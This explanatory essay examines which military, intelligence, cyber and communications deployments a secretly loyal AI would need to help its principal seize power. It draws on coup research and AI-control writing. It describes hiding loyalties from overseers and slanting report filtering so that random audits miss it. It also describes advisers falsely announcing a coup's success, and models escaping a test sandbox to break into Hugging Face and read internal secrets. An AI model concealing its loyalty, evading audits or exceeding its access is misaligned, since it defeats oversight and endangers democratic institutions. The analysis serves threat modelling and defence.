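# Which deployments a secretly loyal AI would need to seize power

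## What a secretly loyal AI is and what seizing power requires

A secretly loyal AI is a system that appears to serve its users while covertly advancing the interests of one person or group, its principal. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) compares such a system to a human spy, but notes a difference in scale. A developer trains a model once and then runs many copies of it, so a whole workforce could share the same loyalty.

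Secret loyalty has become a somewhat more urgent concern because governments now use AI models. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, frontier models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks, support targeting, run scientific work in national laboratories, and write and review a significant volume of production software. The more of this work a model does, the more someone would gain from its secret loyalty.

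How useful a secretly loyal AI would be to its principal depends on where it is deployed. A model that only helps schoolchildren with essays is of very little use, but the same model in an army headquarters, or inside the company building its successor, might be extremely useful. Researchers who take the threat seriously still disagree about which deployments would be enough to take control of a state.

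### Secret loyalty and what resembles it

A secret loyalty is a trained disposition to advance one actor's interests, hidden from users, auditors and other legitimate overseers. That actor, the principal, may be a government, a company or a single executive. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* allows that the principal may also be a role, such as the presidency, in which case the loyalty would presumably pass to the next person in the office.

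Real systems have come close to secret loyalty by accident. In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended and traced it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses the term only for loyalties that someone instils on purpose, so on xAI's account Grok's behaviour doesn't qualify. An accidental loyalty is also less worrying because no principal is planning to use it.

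Some AI systems may be openly loyal, favouring an office-holder's orders because a published document requires it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with those cases. None of these works on a loyalty that nobody outside the plot knows about. Open loyalty can still be dangerous. If developers train a system to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, it may follow an illegal order even though its instructions are public.

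An ordinary backdoor pairs a fixed trigger with a fixed effect. For example, a model might write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain year. Kwon argues in *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* that the difference is who decides what the model does. An attacker who builds a backdoor chooses both the trigger and the behaviour during training, whereas one who instils a secret loyalty supplies a goal, and the model decides case by case whether there is an opportunity, whether acting is worth the risk of discovery, and what to do. The two can overlap, because a password may activate a secret loyalty, after which the model acts on its own judgement. But in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Dave Banerjee does not count a model as secretly loyal if it merely drops its refusals when it reads a password.

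The difference between a backdoor and a general loyalty matters for deployment, meaning the use of a model in a particular organisation, for a particular function, with particular permissions. A backdoor is useful only where its author foresaw the need. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, give the example of a drone that fails to engage any target bearing a certain visual marker, which is useful only to an enemy on the battlefield. A model with a general loyalty could exploit any deployment it received, including ones that did not exist when it was trained, but it would have to be much more capable. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on an attacker's behalf, though they thought models might acquire these in the near future.

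Misalignment, in the usual sense, has no human beneficiary. Training can leave a model with aims that nobody chose (the stock example is maximising the number of paperclips), and such a model might also hide its aims and wait. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* describes what changes when the AI serves a principal. A paperclip maximiser has to trick or pay everyone who helps it, whereas a secretly loyal AI has an ally who may already have money, staff, legal authority and friends in office. The secretly loyal AI is also more constrained, because it cannot serve its principal by wrecking the world the principal lives in.

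The AI's loyalty to a principal makes it harder to say in general which deployments it would need, because the number of functions it has to cover depends on what the principal already controls. A defence minister, for example, needs less from the AI than a software executive does.

### Three conditions for catastrophic harm

In May 2026 Banerjee argued that a secret loyalty can cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at the same time.

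The loyalty condition is that the principal can train the loyalty as intended. This could fail because the model does not understand what the principal wants, though Banerjee thinks that is no longer much of an obstacle. It could also fail because the training spills over into behaviour the principal did not intend. For example, models that researchers trained only on insecure code became malicious in conversations unrelated to software. Such behaviour would expose a secretly loyal model. Banerjee nonetheless sees little evidence that spillover will be a real bottleneck, since experiments with narrow loyalties have produced the intended behaviour and little else.

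The concealment condition is that the AI can hide its loyalty from the developer and other overseers. Banerjee is least sure about this condition. Human sleeper agents hide their loyalty successfully, but they think in private and can meet their handlers unobserved. An AI's overseers can often read its written reasoning, and they can build it a work environment where every channel is monitored. Banerjee guesses that the overseers' advantages shrink as models become more capable.

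The third condition is that the AI must be capable enough to advance the principal's goals, and its users must have deployed it somewhere it can do so. Banerjee says much more about capability than about deployment. He names three capability thresholds, any one of which might suffice: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion (which he admits is speculative) and control of robots or other physical systems. This report is about deployment. If someone has trained a capable model and hidden its loyalty well, in which organisations and jobs would it have to be deployed before its principal could take over a country?

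### The risk factors in Forethought's report

Forethought's report of April 2025 set secret loyalty beside two other ways in which AI could help a small group to take power.

- **Singular loyalty.** Leaders replace soldiers, officials or engineers with AI systems that answer to them alone. Rulers have always depended on the cooperation of many people, and this would remove the dependence. The loyalty need not be secret.
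- **Secret loyalty.** The systems appear to serve the institution and actually serve someone else, most plausibly a senior figure at the company that built them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have the use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking.

Singular and secret loyalties become dangerous only when AI is at work in institutions such as the government and the military. Exclusive access to AI can be dangerous without such deployments, because somebody with a large enough lead could break into other people's systems or build new weapons in private. So an argument about deployments can't cover every route from AI to a coup, and a finding that a country's deployments are safe would not rule out a coup through exclusive access.

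The three can also reinforce each other. A chief executive whose AI engineers openly obey him could order them to put a hidden loyalty into the next model. A secretly loyal model could create exclusive access by underperforming for everyone except its principal, or by giving the principal's opponents subtly bad advice.

All of this depends on Forethought's explicit assumption that the AI is far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. It surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, can do physical work through robots as well as desk work, and runs in millions of copies or more. Forethought thought this plausible within five or ten years but noted broad disagreement about whether and when it would happen. The assumption affects how many deployments a coup would need. That number may be small if the AI can replace a battalion, but if it can only do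 the battalion's administrative work, the soldiers still have to cooperate.

### Coups, executive coups and lasting influence

"Seizing power" covers several things, and they call for different deployments.

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, using force or the threat of force. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. The decisive phase is usually short, and its outcome depends on who has armed units, who can give them orders, and what everyone else believes is happening. A secretly loyal AI would therefore need to be in the few deployments that could influence these factors during that phase. Revealing its loyalty at that point would matter little if the coup succeeded.

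In an executive coup, a leader already in office gains power that nobody can check. It often follows backsliding, in which a government working within the political system gradually removes restraints such as courts and legislatures. In Forethought's illustration, a head of state uses AI for election messaging, surveillance and selective litigation against opponents, invokes emergency powers, and finally dissolves the legislature. The useful deployments are civilian and have to keep working for months or years. Much of this work doesn't require secrecy, because a president can openly order agencies to adopt systems that follow presidential directives. A hidden loyalty would help most inside bodies meant to restrain the president, such as an electoral commission, which would not knowingly install the president's own software.

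Lasting influence over policy falls short of seizing power. Banerjee and Aarne describe intelligence analysts whose systems consistently underestimate an adversary, and policymakers whose briefings lean towards that adversary's interests. They argue that a compromised system used across several departments could shape what institutions know and how they decide. This would require no violence or breach of the constitution, and the principal might be a foreign government with no wish to rule the country. It also requires the least of each deployment, since a model that only writes summaries can do it. But the officials keep their posts and their legal powers, and they can change course once they notice. Showing that a loyal AI could easily tilt policy therefore doesn't show that it could take over the state.

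### How to measure a model's reach

People usually measure how far a model has spread by counting its users. Banerjee and Aarne, citing the accounting firm Ernst & Young, report that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. Adoption is high by that measure, but the figure combines all companies' AI products and leaves out what employees use them for.

Another measure is which functions a model covers. Banerjee and Aarne report that the number of AI contracts at the US Department of Defense rose from 254 to 657 between August 2022 and August 2023, and that the work now includes intelligence analysis, logistics, cyber operations and strategic planning. A list like this is closer to what a would-be principal would care about, though a contract for "strategic planning" could cover anything from a search tool to a system that writes the plans.

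Those cases differ in the model's permissions, meaning what it may read, write, send or start without a person's approval. Permissions are the hardest detail for outsiders to learn, and neither the survey figure nor the contract count shows them.

The three measures can point in opposite directions. Suppose that a defence ministry employs 100,000 people. Model B has 60,000 users, who summarise documents and tidy up emails with it. Model A has 5,000 users, or 5% of the staff, but all of them work in one command, and A drafts every order that the command issues. By share of users, B is twelve times as large. By function, A has the whole of order-drafting in that command. (Scatter the same 5,000 users evenly across the ministry and A would draft about one order in twenty, with other people's drafts all around to compare.)

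A's permissions then determine how useful its position is. If A can only save drafts for an officer to read, every disloyal order has to get past that officer. If A can also send orders, it can issue a disloyal one without anyone reviewing it first. When an officer has to approve each draft but handles so many that approval becomes a reflex, A's permission to draft is in effect close to permission to send.

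Even full control of one command's orders may give little power unless the command is a chokepoint, a function whose control gives leverage over the state out of proportion to its size. The troops around the capital might be a chokepoint, but a truck repair depot probably isn't. Model B would be the better of the two models for gaining lasting influence, because 60,000 people read its summaries. If A and B belong to one model family, meaning they share a developer and some of their training, weights or data, both could have the same secret loyalty, and an outsider would be wrong to count them as two independent systems.

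### The competing answers

On one view, control of enough armed force would be sufficient, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. A second view is that control of intelligence, cyber and communications functions would be enough, because coups often succeed by looking inevitable, and whoever controls what officers see and hear can make a coup look that way. Banerjee's emphasis on automated AI research suggests a third view, that the developer's own systems come first, because a loyalty there could spread into the models that everybody else later adopts. Others would expect a principal to need AI throughout government and the economy, because a new ruler has to keep the country running through strikes and civil disobedience. The most sceptical view is that no deployment is enough while people still hold the key posts and can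 refuse to cooperate.

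## The case that control of armed force is enough

A coup needs to involve only a small part of the state. Most government employees are teachers, clerks, nurses and tax inspectors, and nearly all of them take no part. The outcome depends on whether armed units can hold a few buildings in the capital, and whether other armed units come to force them out. If none come, the new government appears to have the whole army behind it, and resistance looks both dangerous and pointless.

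On this view, a secretly loyal AI would need to control enough force near the seat of government and have a way to keep other forces out of the fight. Its principal could do without control of the treasury, the courts and the power grid, at least at first. Deploying the AI in a few military units might help the principal more than deploying it in every civilian ministry.

### Secretly loyal weapons

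Forethought describes four ways of staging a coup with military AI: openly designing weapons to obey one leader, hacking, secretly building a private army, and relying on secretly loyal AI. In rough outline, the last begins when a developer's internal AI systems become loyal to its chief executive. Those systems help design military robots and drones, and pass the loyalty on to them. The army tests the machines, finds nothing wrong, and replaces soldiers with them in more and more units. The executive can then order a coup at any time, although he has no place in the chain of command.

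In Forethought's illustrative story, Dr Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American AI project. The army deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that are secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House, and the generals find they can't countermand the order.

One objection is that armies inspect what they buy, especially weapons. Forethought answers that one developer might be so far ahead that it is both the main supplier of AI for designing weapons and the only organisation competent to vet that AI. Inspection might also come too late, because if the AI systems that design the weapons are already disloyal, they can put a lot of effort into getting those weapons through the tests. Forethought's answer is much weaker if several developers have similar capabilities, because someone else would then be competent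 to vet the AI.

Forethought thinks such machines would need to make up only a fraction of the army, since a few battalions have won coups before. Tom Davidson, one of the report's authors, discussed this in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that someone with a third of the army ought to lose to someone with two thirds. Davidson agreed, provided the two thirds all know they are on the same side. If they don't, he thought even a tenth of the army could storm the important buildings, threaten the key commanders into silence, and create the impression that much of the military had changed sides. He argued that 10% of AI systems would likewise be enough if they were secretly loyal and the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

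The behaviour of the other 90% of the force seems to matter more than the size of the secretly loyal 10%. An army might sensibly design its robots to stand still when rival leaders give them conflicting orders, since otherwise the robots would pick sides in a civil war. The plotters would then have a passive majority, which human plotters have to obtain by bluffing. If the other machines instead defended the lawful government, they would outnumber the loyal tenth nine to one, and bluffing might not work on them. The fraction of the force needed to seize power therefore depends on what the rest would do.

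### What the record of coups can test

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, merged 14 earlier datasets and checked the events against news archives. They defined a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, and counted it as successful if the perpetrators held power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts in 94 countries, and 227 of the attempts (49.7%) succeeded.

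The coup record supports part of the argument. Small groups within the state have removed its leader more than two hundred times, and most attempts were bloodless, so the winners can't generally have destroyed every rival unit. But the totals don't include how many troops each side had, so they can't confirm the claim about a few battalions. The seven-day threshold is also short, and it shows whether someone took power but little about whether he could govern. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with it.

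Powell and Thyne removed 52 cases in which a sitting chief executive seized extra power, so their success rate doesn't apply to a president with a secretly loyal army. The historical record also comes mostly from countries unlike the ones that build frontier AI. Europe had only 12 attempts in six decades, 4 of them successful. Forethought attributes the rarity of military coups in mature democracies to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. It worries that machines would remove this protection. The record can help show how a coup works once it starts, but not how likely one would be in a democracy that had lost this protection.

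Another reason not to read 49.7% as the odds that a new kind of plotter would face is that plotters choose when to act, as Capozza (2026) points out in *When Coups Win*. They move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution, so the success rate measures how much risk plotters will accept much more than it measures the strength of the governments they attack. Capozza argues that this is why the rate stays near one half even as attempts become much rarer. (Powell and Thyne's data fit this only loosely, since 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 onwards succeeded, but 18 is a small number.) If Capozza is right, secretly loyal weapons might mainly lead to more coup attempts, with about the same proportion succeeding, because plotters would reach their acceptable odds sooner.

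In Capozza's model, a group's weight in a coup comes from arms, command and proximity, and extra people add nothing by themselves. This supports the claim that a small force can be enough. But Capozza also reports that the actors with the least firepower have the highest success rates, which weakens the claim that a small force needs weapons more than anything else.

The coup attempt in Tokyo in February 1936 is a useful test because the force was about the right size. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) describes how junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers, perhaps one or two battalions, in killing political and military leaders and occupying large parts of the city centre. The senior leadership split, and for some hours undecided officers seemed to be drifting towards the rebels. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, and said he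 would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if the generals didn't act. Within days the rebels' soldiers were deserting. The revolt failed because the rebels couldn't keep everyone else from intervening.

Governments sometimes try to guarantee that someone will intervene against a coup by keeping presidential guards, militarised police or other armed bodies outside the army's command. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) studies this practice, called counterbalancing, and finds that coups fail more often against governments that use it. De Bruin also found that creating a new rival force can provoke the officers it threatens, making an attempt more likely in the short run.

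Counterbalancing, or keeping a separate guard to check the army, works against a human conspiracy because the guard's commander doesn't answer to the army's commander. Separate chains of command may not be enough if the guard and the army both use weapons that run on one AI model family, because those weapons may share a secret loyalty. The principal could then keep the guard from leaving its barracks to stop him. Using different suppliers might solve this, but a guard that shares the army's software offers much weaker protection than the historical record would suggest.

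### Why officers join the side they expect to win

The best-known explanation of how small forces win is in Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014). Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election among soldiers won by the more popular side. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains a coordination game as a situation where each person has an incentive to do what the others are doing. Officers don't want to fight their own army, and they particularly don't want to be on the losing side, so they try to guess which side everyone else will support and then support it themselves.

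Singh's evidence includes a statistical study of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and long interviews with officers in Ghana. Most of those officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They had followed their own interests and their responsibility to their soldiers, and both led them to back the side they expected to win. This explains why plotters so often head for the radio station. According to Orbach's summary of Singh, they should use the broadcast to announce that they have already won and that the important people have joined them, rather than to justify the coup. These claims may become true if officers believe them.

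In Singh's theory, tanks outside the radio station matter mainly as evidence. Officers elsewhere hear about them, infer that the army has moved, and act accordingly. This makes a small force more useful, since a few tanks may be enough evidence. But the other officers have to draw the intended conclusion, so a principal with secretly loyal weapons also needs influence over what those officers believe.

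The attempted coup in the Soviet Union in August 1991 shows that beliefs about whether soldiers will obey can outweigh force. The plotters had the support of the senior officers and much more power than the forces loyal to Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were decrepit old generals whose troops were leaving them. The plotters came to doubt that soldiers would obey, called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment, and lost. Secretly loyal weapons might have made a big difference, because Yeltsin would have had a harder time making the plotters doubt machines they knew were loyal to them.

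Other cases suggest that Singh treats officers as too flexible. In Germany on 20 July 1944, the plotters told officers that the whole army had joined them, which swayed many for part of the afternoon. Once Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even some supporters deserted. Orbach argues that ideology limited what anyone could believe, since both sides assumed that German soldiers would not turn against a living Hitler. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, raises a related problem, using a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana. Singh says the plotters nearly won because they controlled the messages. Rabinowitz points out that they lost when loyal mid-level officers arrested them, which suggests to her that loyalty outweighed messaging.

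Both critics still think that coordination matters a great deal. Their cases mainly show that officers already have beliefs about who deserves obedience, and that a claim of victory has to be plausible given those beliefs. This is a problem for the head of an AI company, because officers would find it much harder to believe that the army had gone over to him than to a popular general, even if they could see his robots outside.

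### Is an AI's placement like an officer's rank?

Singh divides plotters into three levels: generals at the top, then the majors and colonels who command fighting units, then junior officers and enlisted men. He finds that the chance of success rises with rank. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup agency and prospects for democracy*, found a large gap of the same kind in 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts and combat officers in 29%. (That works out at about 146 of 191 and 83 of 286.)

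If these figures applied directly to AI, a model that advises the general staff would resemble an elite officer, and a model that runs the tanks would resemble a colonel with a battalion. The adviser would then be a much more dangerous deployment, even though it has no weapons.

But Albrecht and colleagues classed plotters by whether they belonged to the political elite, not by rank. They count Colonel Nasser as a combat officer in Egypt's 1952 coup, when he was an outsider, and as an elite officer in 1954, when he sat on the ruling junta, although the general he pushed aside still outranked him. When they compared their coding with De Bruin's data, 49 of their combat-officer coups had a general among the plotters, and 40 of their elite coups had none. So the gap in success rates is between political insiders and outsiders, and answering an insider's questions doesn't make an AI adviser a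 political insider.

Senior officers can make people expect that others will obey. Davidson describes a tactic from Singh's book in which the plotters call a meeting of the top commanders, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait for objections. Nobody objects, and each person takes the others' silence as agreement. A general can do this, but an AI on the general staff could at most help arrange the meeting.

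High office doesn't guarantee this ability either. Powell and Thyne mention Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, whose 1962 coup attempt failed because he couldn't gain support throughout the military. A principal like Dia might gain a lot from secretly loyal battalions, whereas a chief of staff who already has the army's respect may hardly need them.

The analogy also understates the AI's advantages. An officer occupies one post, and conspirators risk exposure with every colleague they approach. Copies of one model could be advising the chief of staff, a colonel and a radio operator at the same time, with no need for recruitment. No group of human plotters has had a position like that, so we can't use historical success rates to estimate how much it would help. Those rates are probably better evidence about which principals are dangerous than about which deployments are.

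### An adviser that says the coup has already won

Command support, the software that gathers information, proposes plans and passes orders for commanders, could matter in a coup even if humans still controlled every weapon. In a scenario from Forethought, an army relies on AI for strategic advice, and most personnel use the same adviser because it is better than those from competing companies. During a crisis with a foreign power, some senior officers decide that the civilian government will fatally compromise national security. They break into the advice system and have it tell everyone at once that the coup is a done deal with broad military support. They then secure the main government buildings, and nobody in the army seriously opposes them.

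The officers in this story use hacking, but Forethought notes that a secret loyalty would also work. The plotters wouldn't have to break in, since the adviser would already be loyal to them. They would still need people with guns to occupy the buildings, but the adviser would spare them from having to persuade the rest of the army, which is most of the work of a coup if Singh is right.

A toy example shows why this could succeed or collapse so quickly. Suppose that ten commanders have troops near the capital, and each will back the coup if he expects at least five of the other nine to back it. At first they all expect each other to stay loyal, so they all do. Then eight of them consult the same adviser, which falsely reports that nearly all their colleagues have joined. If all eight believe the report, they join, the other two see eight units on that side and follow, and within an hour the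 report has become true. If only four believe it, each soon finds that he has just three companions and goes back to barracks.

So most of the officers who matter must rely on the same adviser, enough of them must believe it on this subject, and they must have no quick way to check what it says.

Reliance on the same AI may be the easiest of these to achieve. It only has to extend to the commanders who could reach the capital in time, not the whole army. Having contracts with several suppliers gives the army little protection if everyone prefers the same product. Shared reliance also undermines the most natural check, which is to phone a colleague. The colleague may pass on the same news from the same source, and the officer may take it as confirmation.

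Getting officers to believe the announcement seems harder. An officer who trusts a system completely on fuel consumption may not trust it at all on who is running the country. A planning tool that announces a change of government would look hacked, and in the main version of Forethought's scenario it has been hacked. Once officers suspect tampering, they might even take the announcement as a sign that the plotters have little else to rely on. But an officer who fears being the last to switch sides has little time to weigh his doubts.

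Recent history is least encouraging for plotters when it comes to the outside check. In Turkey in 2016, rebels occupied a major television station and broadcast to the nation. President Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone, the main opposition parties denounced the coup, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that plotters in a modern country can't monopolise even most channels of information and will have to compete with opponents they can't silence. An adviser wouldn't need a monopoly if officers trusted it more than television for a few hours. But the plotters in 1944 also had a few hours before one credible broadcast ended their coup. The more an adviser's claims depend on nobody hearing from the president, the more its principal also needs control over communications.

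### What command-support systems do now

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a project that began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It puts satellite images, video and other intelligence on a shared map, marks possible targets, and helps staff nominate a target, choose a weapon and get a commander's approval. It has its own suppliers and now uses language models from outside companies, so its relevance to the argument depends partly on whose models those are.

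Those models have been used in real operations. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US forces had used Claude, Anthropic's model, in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, though what Claude did remained unclear. During the strikes on Iran that began at the end of February, the press reported that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the command, said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

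On these accounts, people still decide whether to approve a target and whether to fire, and officers still give units their orders. But a commander who receives hundreds of ranked targets may approve some reflexively, without examining each one closely. A secretly loyal model in this position could probably distort a war. It is much harder to see how it could take over a government, because staff use it to locate foreign missile launchers, not to decide which president to obey.

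The gap is larger for weapons. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that military AI systems were designed only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping within the law. It added that these systems were not autonomous or widespread enough for even a successful hack to enable a coup. Militaries have since made more use of language models in targeting, but helping human staff plan strikes is very different from replacing the troops who guard a capital. No army has replaced whole infantry battalions with machines that need no human operators. Until one does, a principal who wants to use armed force inside his own country has to persuade soldiers, who can refuse.

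The adviser scenario needs less new technology, because much of the software already exists. Officers would mainly have to get into the habit of asking it, and no one else, what the rest of their own army is doing.

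## The case that intelligence, cyber and communications functions are enough

In Forethought's adviser scenario, the plotters still needed armed men, but only to enter undefended buildings. Some go further and ask whether the AI needs any connection with weapons at all. The soldiers, police and guards who could stop a coup act on what they are told. If a secretly loyal AI controlled what officials know, which of their systems work and which messages reach them, its principal might win because those forces never turned up.

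To stop a coup, a government's defenders have to find out about it in time, have equipment that works, and agree on what to do. Intelligence analysis provides the warning, cyber operations keep the equipment running or disable it, and government communications carry the orders. All of this is desk work, so AI could take over much of it long before AI could replace an infantry battalion. These functions also involve far fewer people than the army does.

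Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, contrasts the "hard power" of an AI that directs machines with "just informational leverage", which implies that informational leverage is weaker. But if a coup's success depends on what officers expect each other to do, as Singh argues, informational leverage could matter more than that phrase suggests.

A general may already have a few hundred armed supporters, while an executive at an AI company probably has none. Here, a function is enough on its own if the executive could take power with a loyal AI deployed only in that function.

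### Intelligence analysis

The intelligence offices that watch the state's own soldiers and officials, such as the domestic security service and military counterintelligence, are probably chokepoints for a coup. So is the small staff who prepare the head of government's briefings. Together they are a small part of the intelligence workforce. Most intelligence work has little to do with coups, and analysts who count another country's submarines, for example, are unlikely to notice a plot at home.

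A secretly loyal AI that screens intelligence reports could hide a plot by leaving reports out. Suppose a security service receives 10,000 reports a week, and a model picks 200 for analysts to read. A plot among army officers produces six reports that an honest model would have picked. The loyal model ranks them below the cut-off and promotes six dull ones instead. The analysts still get 200 sensible reports, and only 12 of the 10,000 decisions differ from the honest model's. An auditor who checked 100 decisions at random would have about an 11% chance of seeing any of the 12, and would then have to recognise it as wrong.

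Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. An evaluator can ask many similar questions and see which way the answers lean. Banerjee and Aarne add that detection becomes much harder if the model can scheme, since it could then hide its intentions from evaluators and show the bias only in real work. A model with a general secret loyalty is harder to detect, also because it doesn't need to be biased about everything. Its principal may only care about one plot in one week.

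The AI could also use its reports to discredit the principal's opponents. Suppose the commander of the capital's garrison would certainly resist a coup. A model that drafts his security assessment could emphasise every rumour about him and omit the innocent explanations, until a nervous minister transfers him. But the commander will ask to see the evidence, and someone from outside the service may read the file. Hiding a plot therefore looks easier than framing the people who might stop it, because people can't dispute a report they never receive.

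Slanted estimates might even lead officers to plot a coup. The officers in Forethought's adviser scenario act because they distrust the government's handling of a foreign crisis. If their analysts' software exaggerated the threat, they could come to distrust the government sincerely, without anyone recruiting them. The principal would still have to make sure the officers put the right person in charge afterwards, which seems hard to arrange through intelligence reports.

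All this requires only modest permissions, because the model has to read widely and write summaries but doesn't have to send anything. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) cite the Congressional Research Service on the use of AI for intelligence analysis across the US defence department and the national security agencies. They argue that a model with access to classified material poses the same risk as a human insider. They are writing about misaligned AI rather than AI loyal to a principal, but the access is the same in both cases.

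The human examples given by Pistillo and colleagues include Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who gave counterintelligence information to a foreign state and hid it for decades, and Ana Montes, the senior Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, who had access to the identities of American covert agents. These cases show how much harm one trusted person with access can do. They are weaker evidence that an insider could control what a government knows, because neither Hanssen nor Montes could choose what every other analyst read, as a model that sifts the reports for every desk could. Pistillo and colleagues also point out that most insider-risk rules define an insider as a person, so insider-risk programmes may not cover AI models.

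Governments traditionally check an intelligence estimate against a rival agency's. This works if the rival has its own sources and its own way of sifting them. If both agencies use the same model family to sift the same intercepts, they may agree because they share the same errors, and ministers will probably find the agreement reassuring.

Raw sources are another check, if somebody reads them. An analyst who can search all 10,000 reports could in principle find the missing six, but people rarely read material that a trusted system has ranked as dull. Sources outside government help too. Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of the American raid on Osama bin Laden. The Pakistani military didn't see the US forces coming, but a local man heard the helicopters and posted about them live. No security service could have filtered out his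 posts. But they could have warned the Pakistani army only if someone there had seen and understood them in time, and agencies now want AI to do that kind of work.

Human informants may be the most robust check. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI may undermine the security of electronic communications, making human sources more important. The article is about recruiting foreign agents, but the point seems to apply at home too. A captain who tells a minister about a plot in person bypasses the model completely. If he tells a case officer instead, the model may be able to intercept the warning when the officer types up the report.

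Intelligence analysis would almost certainly not be enough on its own for a military coup. It could help conceal the plot, but concealment mostly stops working once troops move, because commanders can see tanks in the street without an intelligence report. A general with a few hundred supporters would gain a large advantage from getting that far undetected, and might then win by ordinary means. An executive with no supporters would have nothing to conceal. Intelligence analysis might help more in an executive coup, where power shifts over months and there may never be a moment when everyone can see what has happened.

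### Cyber operations

Where a government deploys an AI matters because the AI's permissions normally limit what it can do. Those limits are least reliable for a model that is good at breaking into computers. Such a model might use a minor position to gain a major one, and a list of its official deployments would then understate its reach.

Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit security flaws. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both with reduced refusals for the test. The models had no direct internet access, but they found a way to get it. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its live systems to look for them. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models had gone to extreme lengths to achieve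 "a rather narrow testing goal".

OpenAI published a longer technical report in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a customer's environment at Modal Labs. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

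The models were cheating on a test. No secret loyalty was involved and nobody was hoping to gain power, so the incident is evidence only about capability. That evidence is quite strong, because a list of deployments made beforehand would have placed the models in one closed test environment, yet they ended up with access at several organisations.

The incident's implications for detection are less clear. Both companies noticed the activity, and Hugging Face's security team stopped it on its own systems, which should discourage anyone who hopes to run such an operation unseen for months. But Axios also reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents access the internet without permission. So several weeks passed between the first signs and an effective response,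 which is much longer than the decisive phase of a coup usually lasts.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured similar abilities in a more controlled way. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether a model can take them over. In April 2026, AISI described a range with a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. In May, it reported that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

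AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. It had stronger defences than the earlier ranges and, unlike them, no planted route in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, never solved it. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

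A government network differs from AISI's test range in important ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats. The range had automated protection but no security team, and nothing that would respond to an intrusion. It was small, had no real users, and didn't use the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

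AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't describe the public versions. How much protection the safeguards offer depends on the principal. A foreign spy who had tampered with a model's training would still have to get past the developer's safeguards, but a principal who was the developer's chief executive might be able to have them switched off.

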